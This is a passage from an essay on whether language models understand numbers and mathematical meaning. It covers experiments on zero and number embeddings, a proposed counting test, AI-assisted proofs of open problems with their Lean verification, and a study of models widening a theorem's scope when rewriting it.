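The failure may reflect what the training examples taught the networks about the token "0" rather than the lack of a concept. No answer in the examples began with "0", and no question contained it, so the networks had learned never to start an answer with it. They had, however, seen problems like 3 − 3 + 4 = 4, which show that the result of 3 − 3 makes no difference when added to 4. They still had to discover that "0" is the name for that result.

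This handicap can't explain the whole result. Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment, holding out each of the other digits in turn, and the network did much better with digits in the middle of the range, such as 4 and 5. Nine was nearly as hard as zero. When the researchers switched to base eight, where 7 is the highest digit, 0 and 7 were the hardest. They suggest that the network can fill a gap between digits it knows but can't extend the series beyond either end. Zero therefore seems to be hard largely because of its position, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether a network can form the idea of nothing.

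The English text may have taught the network something about "nothing" or about number words. But training on any large body of structured data might have given it better starting weights, and the experiment didn't include a comparison that would rule this out.

### Number order in a model's embeddings

A model may represent the order of numbers even if it can't use that order well in a test. *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (Wennberg and Henter, 2024) examined eight ALBERT models trained only on text. It applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points is most spread out, to the models' embeddings of the numbers from zero to twenty, written both as digits and as words.

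Digits and number words formed two separate groups, but the values in both increased roughly along the same direction. Larger numbers lay closer together, as they do on a logarithmic scale. The pattern was similar in all eight models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But zero and twenty were out of place, and the words "eighth", "ninth" and "tenth" were often in the wrong order.

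Text alone can therefore teach a model the approximate order of the numbers and the link between "7" and "seven". But some of the pattern may reflect how common the words are. Small numbers occur more often than large ones, so arranging numbers by frequency would produce something much like a number line with the large numbers squeezed together. Round numbers, which writers use often, also lay closer to the middle than their neighbours. Wennberg and Henter suggest that frequency may affect the spacing. They did not test whether altering the embeddings changed the model's answers, so the embeddings could contain the order without the model using it.

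### A Give-N task for a text-only model

Of these tests, only Give-N and the test with counters require someone to match a number to a collection of objects. The tests of models concern relations among symbols, including the link between "three" and "3". A model could pass all of them and still be like a child who counts well but grabs a handful when asked for a specific number of objects. Mahendra and colleagues list counting among the skills they did not test.

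One could ask a text-only model to write "pear" exactly 23 times. Asking it for four apples would be unfair, because failure would only show that it can't handle physical objects. The items to be counted should match the units the model receives. Letters would be a poor choice because a tokenizer may give the model a whole word as one token, and counting the letters would then be like asking a child to count sweets inside a closed bag.

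The test should also rule out the model's equivalent of the last word rule. In ordinary text, a request for ten animals often precedes a list numbered from 1 to 10, so a model could produce the right length by continuing the numerals. Asking for unusual lengths and unnumbered items would make this harder. The experimenter could also give the model a row of 17 pears and ask it to make the row 23, which is close to asking a child to fix Kermit's apples. Another task could ask for one fork for each guest in a list, without using any number word. This matters because, according to Le (2025), knowing that a number word applies equally to two collections requires recognising that their members can be paired off, as well as knowing the word.

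The errors would also be informative. A model that writes 22 or 24 pears when asked for 23 has the quantity approximately right, while one that writes nine whether asked for 14 or 40 is behaving like Wynn's youngest children.

A model that could count words, lines and brackets equally well, without separate training for each, would be using numbers for more than relations between numerals. Some critics would say that a row of words is still only text, but if Frege was right that people can count anything thinkable, that includes words.

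Existing models have read many descriptions of collections, so passing such a test would not show how they learned to do it. Researchers could instead train a new network on text that contains the count list and many sums, but never puts a number word next to the things it counts. They could then add examples that match "one", "two" and "three" to rows of words, and ask the network for rows of five or eight. If it needed separate examples for each further number, it would have learned the number words one by one, like a child who hasn't yet grasped how counting gives the size of a collection. If it produced the larger rows correctly without more examples, the count list and examples of the first three numbers would have been enough for it to learn the rest.

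## What success in research mathematics does and does not show

The networks that could not extend arithmetic to zero, which Zeng and colleagues reported on in June 2026, were small. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In November, specialists certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A mathematician had found the proof with the help of Anthropic's Claude.

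### From contest problems to open ones

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*, it worked in plain text without code or internet access, and three former winners graded its proofs. At the time, the best models solved only about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%. Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected the problems in between, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

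In August 2026, an internal version of Astra produced arguments for ten open problems, which had no known solutions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and that the model translated each argument into Lean. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling that question.

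On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published the results it judged significant. The collection therefore shows the model's best work rather than its success rate.

### Which results outsiders have checked

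About 42% of the main results in the October release have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, one with a sign error and two that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions contain errors, possibly serious ones.

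When the manuscripts came out, nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed its claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, or its claimed solution of a problem about operator algebras that dates from the 1940s. In another manuscript, OpenAI claims that the Riemann zeta function is never zero where the real part of its input exceeds 7/8. This follows from the Riemann hypothesis, so the November proof of that hypothesis implies that the claim is true, but not that OpenAI's own argument for it was sound.

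Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the Riemann proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a new result on the Navier–Stokes equations on 20 November, but outsiders had not yet checked it when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared. In early December, the Clay Institute was still deciding whether its rules allow a prize for a proof that relied so heavily on Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

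### What checked training adds to text

These results test more than next-token learning. OpenAI trained its Olympiad model with reinforcement learning, and did not even name the model behind the October manuscripts. After training, developers can also improve results by sampling hundreds or thousands of attempts from a model and keeping one that passes a check, as Asperti and colleagues describe.

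Sampling can make a model look much more reliable than it is. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps and the model chooses a good step 90% of the time. It then completes the proof in about one attempt in 200, since

$$0.9^{50}\approx0.005$$

With 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Someone who sees only the successful proof cannot tell this model from one that gets every step right. But a model that knew nothing could not have found the proof just by having a checker test its guesses. If only one of ten possible moves were good at each of the 50 steps, random guessing would succeed on average once in $10^{50}$ attempts. The model must have learned a great deal about which moves to try, and much of that probably came from text.

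Bender and Koller's argument is about pure string prediction, so it doesn't cover systems trained with checks. But a formal checker needs no referents, and its verdicts contain no information about quantities. The results therefore still count against the view that research-level competence requires referents, though they don't show that text alone would have been enough. Comparing one model before and after training with checks, on the same unpublished problems and with the same number of attempts, would help separate the contribution of the text from that of the checks.

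Human help complicates the argument more than the kernel does. When people grade proofs, their feedback depends on what they think the proofs mean. People also guide the work. Alpöge, for example, chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that he had not mastered.

The models also drew on existing mathematics. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. This weakens the claim that the model found everything by itself, but it could not have recalled complete proofs that did not yet exist. At most, it recalled parts and had to work out how to combine them, as human mathematicians also do.

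### Whether a theorem says what its author meant

As the example of subtraction in Lean showed, a proof checker cannot tell whether a formal statement says what people meant. The same risk arises with famous problems. The Riemann hypothesis says that, for every complex number *s*,

$$\zeta(s)=0\ \text{ and }\ s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

where ζ is the zeta function and Re(*s*) is the real part of *s*. Suppose someone mistakenly adds the condition Re(*s*) > 1. The zeta function has no zeros in that region, so the new statement is true for the dull reason that there is nothing to check. Mathematicians have known how to prove this for a long time. Lean would accept the proof, even if the file called the theorem "Riemann hypothesis".

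The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) separates checking the proof from checking that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code. Two programs confirmed that his theorem was exactly the statement Mathlib calls the Riemann hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. These checks all compare the form of expressions, so the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had examined Mathlib's statement to establish that it really is the Riemann hypothesis.

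Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can never accept a false proof. These guarantees are "relative to set theory", according to the full text of the announcement reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026). In Frege's terms, a guarantee about every possible proof belongs to the theory of the game and needs assumptions of its own.

A formalist can say that the experts merely compared two texts, a textbook definition and a piece of code. A program could make the comparison if the textbook were also translated into code, but someone would still have to judge that translation by deciding whether a formal sentence means the same as an informal one. A formalist will call this skill in using two languages, while a defender of reference will say that the experts know which function they have in mind. Either way, it requires interpretation that the kernel doesn't do.

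A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for the September proof about fluids did not correspond to the accompanying paper. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says that its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the Lean check would be good evidence for the theorem but no evidence for the argument in the paper.

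People can judge what a theorem means without understanding why it is true. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Proving this is the first half of another million-dollar question. Five physicists confirmed that the Lean version matched that half, but said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Alpöge likewise warned that his summary of Claude's part of the Riemann argument "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. If understanding mathematics means grasping why a result holds, even people who rightly trust these theorems don't yet understand them.

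### From vector spaces to modules

*Objects Without Morphisms* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, preserve a statement's meaning when they rewrite it from the language of one branch of mathematics into that of another. In the most revealing cases, one branch was more general than the other.

A vector space is a collection of things, such as arrows, that one can add together and multiply by numbers from a field. A field is a number system, such as the fractions, in which one can divide by anything except zero. A module follows the same rules, but its multipliers may come from a system without division, such as the whole numbers and their negatives. Vector spaces are therefore a special kind of module.

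One of the statements was "Every vector space admits a basis". A basis is a set of elements from which one can build every element in exactly one way. Claude Opus 5 rewrote this as "Every module admits a basis", which is false. Take a two-hour clock with the elements 0 and 1, and let the multipliers be whole numbers. Only 1 could serve as a basis, but

$$0\times1=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad2\times1=0$$

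so one can build 0 in two ways. This can't happen in a vector space over the fractions, because if 2*v* = 0, dividing by 2 gives *v* = 0. A faithful version would say that every module *over a field* has a basis. The original doesn't mention a field because the term "vector space" already implies one.

The same change of words can also produce a true statement. Suppose an operation *P* on a vector space respects addition and multiplication by numbers, and that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Any element *x* then splits into two parts:

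$$x=\big(x-P(x)\big)+P(x)$$

*P* sends the first part to zero and leaves the second unchanged. This doesn't require division, so the result also holds for modules, and Claude's rewrite was correct. But when Claude made the same substitution in "every subspace has a complementary subspace", the new statement was false. In the whole numbers, for example, a complement of the even numbers could share only 0 with them. But if it contained 3, it would also contain 2 × 3 = 6, which is even.

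Wang and colleagues had judges assess the truth, content and scope of each rewrite separately, without knowing which model had written it. Scope here means the range of objects that a statement is about. On 45 statements that they had kept back from their first analysis, the seven models produced these results:

| Direction of the rewrite | Same scope | Wider | Narrower | Not comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
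| Towards the general branch | 36.5% | 60.6% | 0% | 2.9% |
| Towards the specific branch | 70.7% | 0.3% | 28.3% | 0.6% |

The 60.6% includes rewrites that openly announced the wider scope. Most of the rewrites probably did not announce it, since 46 of 55 widened statements in an earlier run with GPT-5.6 Sol gave no sign of the change. Carelessness about scope would have produced errors in both directions, so it does not explain the one-sided pattern. Wang and colleagues propose that the models swap nouns without working out which hypotheses the new nouns require.

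### Controls and human statements

The judges found almost no widening in the second row, but they may have been bad at spotting it. To check, Wang and colleagues deleted the limiting hypothesis from 28 statements and mixed these with 28 unaltered rewrites. The judges marked all 28 altered statements as wider and none of the others. A judge from another model family agreed with the first on the scope of 180 rewrites, and an expert who read 60 blind also agreed closely. In an earlier run, the researchers also used pairs of branches where neither was simply more general. On these pairs, the models tended to lose content but seldom widened the scope.

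They then tested three models on 25 statements that people had written for the online encyclopaedia ProofWiki. The models widened 93.3% of these and carried over the missing hypothesis in only three of 72 rewrites (4.2%). The 4.2% describes the models' rewrites, although the paper's abstract gives it as a rate for "human statements", which makes it sound as if people usually omit the hypothesis too. ProofWiki's own statements in the three more specific branches included the hypothesis 16.6%, 46.7% and 17.1% of the time, even though the vocabulary already implied it. These human rates are rough, because the word search used to calculate them also counts irrelevant uses, and nobody asked mathematicians to do the rewriting task.

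The rate of widening ranged from 46.7% for Claude Opus 5, the most capable of the seven models, to 73.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. Differences this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.097), and Opus widened 92% of the statements from ProofWiki. The study therefore gives little reason to think more capable models avoid the error, though seven models are too few to rule that out.

### A gap in knowledge or a habit

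The basic instruction asked the models only to rewrite the statement "in the language of the target framing", not to keep the same scope. A mathematician who noticed that a theorem about vector spaces also holds for modules might gladly state the general version. Opus kept the original scope in none of the 21 cases where dropping the hypothesis made no difference, but in 6 of the 12 where dropping it would make the statement false. It therefore seems somewhat sensitive to truth, which fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' view that the model doesn't evaluate what it writes. Even so, keeping the scope in only half of the cases where it matters most is a poor result.

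When told to state every hypothesis needed to make the rewrite exactly as strong as the original, Opus included the missing one in 33 of 37 cases, up from 8. For the statement about bases, it specified a field and also mentioned the axiom of choice, which the proof requires. Opus could therefore supply the missing hypotheses, but usually did so only when asked.

Wang and colleagues give this result less weight because the instruction also made Opus keep more unnecessary hypotheses when rewriting in the other direction. They conclude that the instruction changed how much the model wrote, not how it decided what to include. But missing hypotheses are more serious than unnecessary ones because they can make a theorem false. The instruction corrected most of the serious errors, so I think the study is better evidence of a bad habit than of a missing concept. All seven models were general-purpose,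 and models trained specifically to translate mathematics into Lean may behave differently.

### What each position predicts

Formalists can explain both the proofs and the errors. For them a proof is a derivation, so a system whose symbols refer to nothing may be able to find one. Replacing "vector space" with "module" is an illegal move, because a translation must turn axioms into theorems, as Beltrami's dictionary for geometry did. Formalists can also predict that models will make this kind of omission less often when they work in Lean, where the statement has to include the type of multiplier. But formalism is a view about mathematics, not networks, so if the models had failed at research mathematics, that would not have refuted it.

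Frege and Searle allowed that someone could manipulate symbols perfectly without understanding them, so neither the proofs nor the errors test their view. Bender and Koller do predict that a form-only system will fail some sufficiently sensitive test, and they could cite the scope errors as such a failure, since the models seem to lose track of what a statement is about. But it is hard to see what objects one could show a model to teach it the difference between a vector space and a module, which people learn from definitions and examples in textbooks.

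The view that models match patterns predicts that their errors will follow the wording they are given, as in the GSM-Symbolic tests with irrelevant remarks. Wang and colleagues found good evidence for this. Opus mostly copied whatever the source contained, mentioning the field in 82.2% of its rewrites into the language of vector spaces, where it was unnecessary, and in 4.4% of those into the language of modules, where it was needed. The proofs of open problems are harder for this view to explain. Its defenders can attribute them to recombined fragments and extensive search, but must then say how new a proof would have to be to count against their view.

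For structuralists, knowing what a vector space is includes knowing how it relates to other structures, so a model that carries a theorem's terms over to another theory but loses its hypotheses has learned only part of the structure. They would expect more training on such relations to repair the error without contact with physical objects. One could train a model on faithful rewrites of theorems from vector spaces to modules and from probability to measure theory, then test it on a pair of branches absent from that training. The model should improve on the new pair too if it has learned how hypotheses carry over between theories, but mostly on the pairs it practised if it has learned only which phrases go together.
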